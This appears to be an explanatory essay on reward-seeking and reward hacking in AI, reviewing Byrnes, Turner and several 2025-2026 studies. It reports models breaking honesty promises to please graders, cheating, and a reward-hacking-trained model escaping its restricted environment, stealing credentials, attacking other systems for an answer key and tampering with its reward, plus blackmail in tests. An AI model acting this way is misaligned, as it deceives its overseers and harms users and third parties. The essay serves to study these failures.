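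Byrnes shows convincingly that the proposal is incomplete. His claim that such a system would almost certainly turn on people needs more support, because finding faults in every reward function so far doesn't show how badly a trained agent would behave. He thinks a good reward function probably exists. Readers have also questioned how much of human success the reward function explains. Byrnes contrasts a person who learns to drive in about a week with companies that have spent 15 years and billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Two commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* answer that the learner driver has had years of everyday experience, and that generations of engineers have redesigned roads to suit human drivers. The same could be true of kindness, which children practise for years in families and schools that make it fairly easy.

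Another commenter points out that developers already use richer rewards than a step count. They write principles for a model's conduct and have another language model judge its answers by them. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint that reward functions are too crude, because the judge can respond to what an answer means, though it can still miss a lie.

One of Byrnes's predictions looks too optimistic. In April 2025 he described the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as a minor problem that the big AI companies would correct very soon without new ideas. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The problem he expected from a future kind of AI seems to have appeared earlier, in systems he thought developers could fix.

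### Running right, or running for the coin

An early experiment supports Turner's claim that agents needn't pursue reward, but also shows that they can still learn the wrong goal. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned full reward during training, so the reward didn't favour either. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

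A language model could likewise learn "please the grader" instead of "help the user", and the two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards helping. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The documents never described how AI systems behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior from its training documents.

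The researchers tested two checkpoints of o3, copies that OpenAI had saved during a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
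|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

For other tests, the researchers measured such differences in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This prevents the gap from looking small just because one rate is already near 0 or 100%. By this measure, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The researchers found that they had to use opposed beliefs. In a preliminary version, they told models about only one authority's wishes, and models trained to please someone else often adopted those wishes too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, and reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law. When the researchers gave models two authorities with opposing wishes, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially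 trained models was trying to please.

The late checkpoint also followed the grader more on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded even numbers.

This is strong evidence that reward training can make a language model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't show that the model values reward as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure would give the same result for a model that pleased graders to protect some other goal. Similarly, an employee who does whatever her appraisal form measures may love good appraisals or may just want to keep her job. Either motive could lead her to neglect work that the form doesn't measure.

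### Cheating that spreads

Training tasks often contain loopholes, such as a test that a program can pass without doing the job. Researchers call exploiting these loopholes reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking in realistic training tasks to misbehaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a model trained on open cheating starts to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. When Højmark's team ran their own tests, an open model trained to cheat in this way shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

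Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tried this on a much larger scale at Anthropic. To see what an ordinary training run might produce if nobody worked hard to prevent cheating, they trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 real training tasks that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to exploit the loopholes, then did far worse things in simulations. It broke out of its restricted computer environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons, then checked that the target appeared to be real and went ahead anyway.

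The version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of cheating from that of a lot of extra training. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for recent real incidents. They based one simulation on such an incident, reported by OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In that simulation, the model tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and to take control of the grader.

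Turner's essay never ruled out a model finding a loophole in a task. But the Anthropic model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which comes much closer to what he thought unlikely. Still, it appeared to behave well when no grader was in sight and misbehaving wouldn't earn anything, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task. So it doesn't match the most alarming picture, of an AI that seizes permanent control of its reward. The usual tests of a model's conduct gave little hint of what it would do for a high score, so it was also hard to catch.

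### The same act with a different meaning

Developers can sometimes change what a model learns from cheating without changing the reward. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training to do the thing they don't want it to do later. Suppose a teacher sets a quiz and a boy copies the answers from the back of the book. If he gets full marks, he may learn that cheating works. If the teacher had asked the class to find every way of beating the quiz, the boy would have got the same marks for the same copying, but he would have learned to follow instructions.

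This fits Turner's pizza example, since reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an act, and the instruction changes those thoughts. It also resembles how people interpret praise according to the situation. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that works by bringing what developers ask for closer to what they reward, but can still have unwanted effects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of spreading misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. For example, the boy might behave perfectly in lessons but cheat whenever a task looked like a quiz.

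Developers therefore have to be careful how they check that a remedy has worked. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely. Anthropic also found that training a model directly on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behaviour without necessarily improving behaviour elsewhere. A model that follows its grader could also pass a test for the wrong reason. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what graders wanted, and it sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that.
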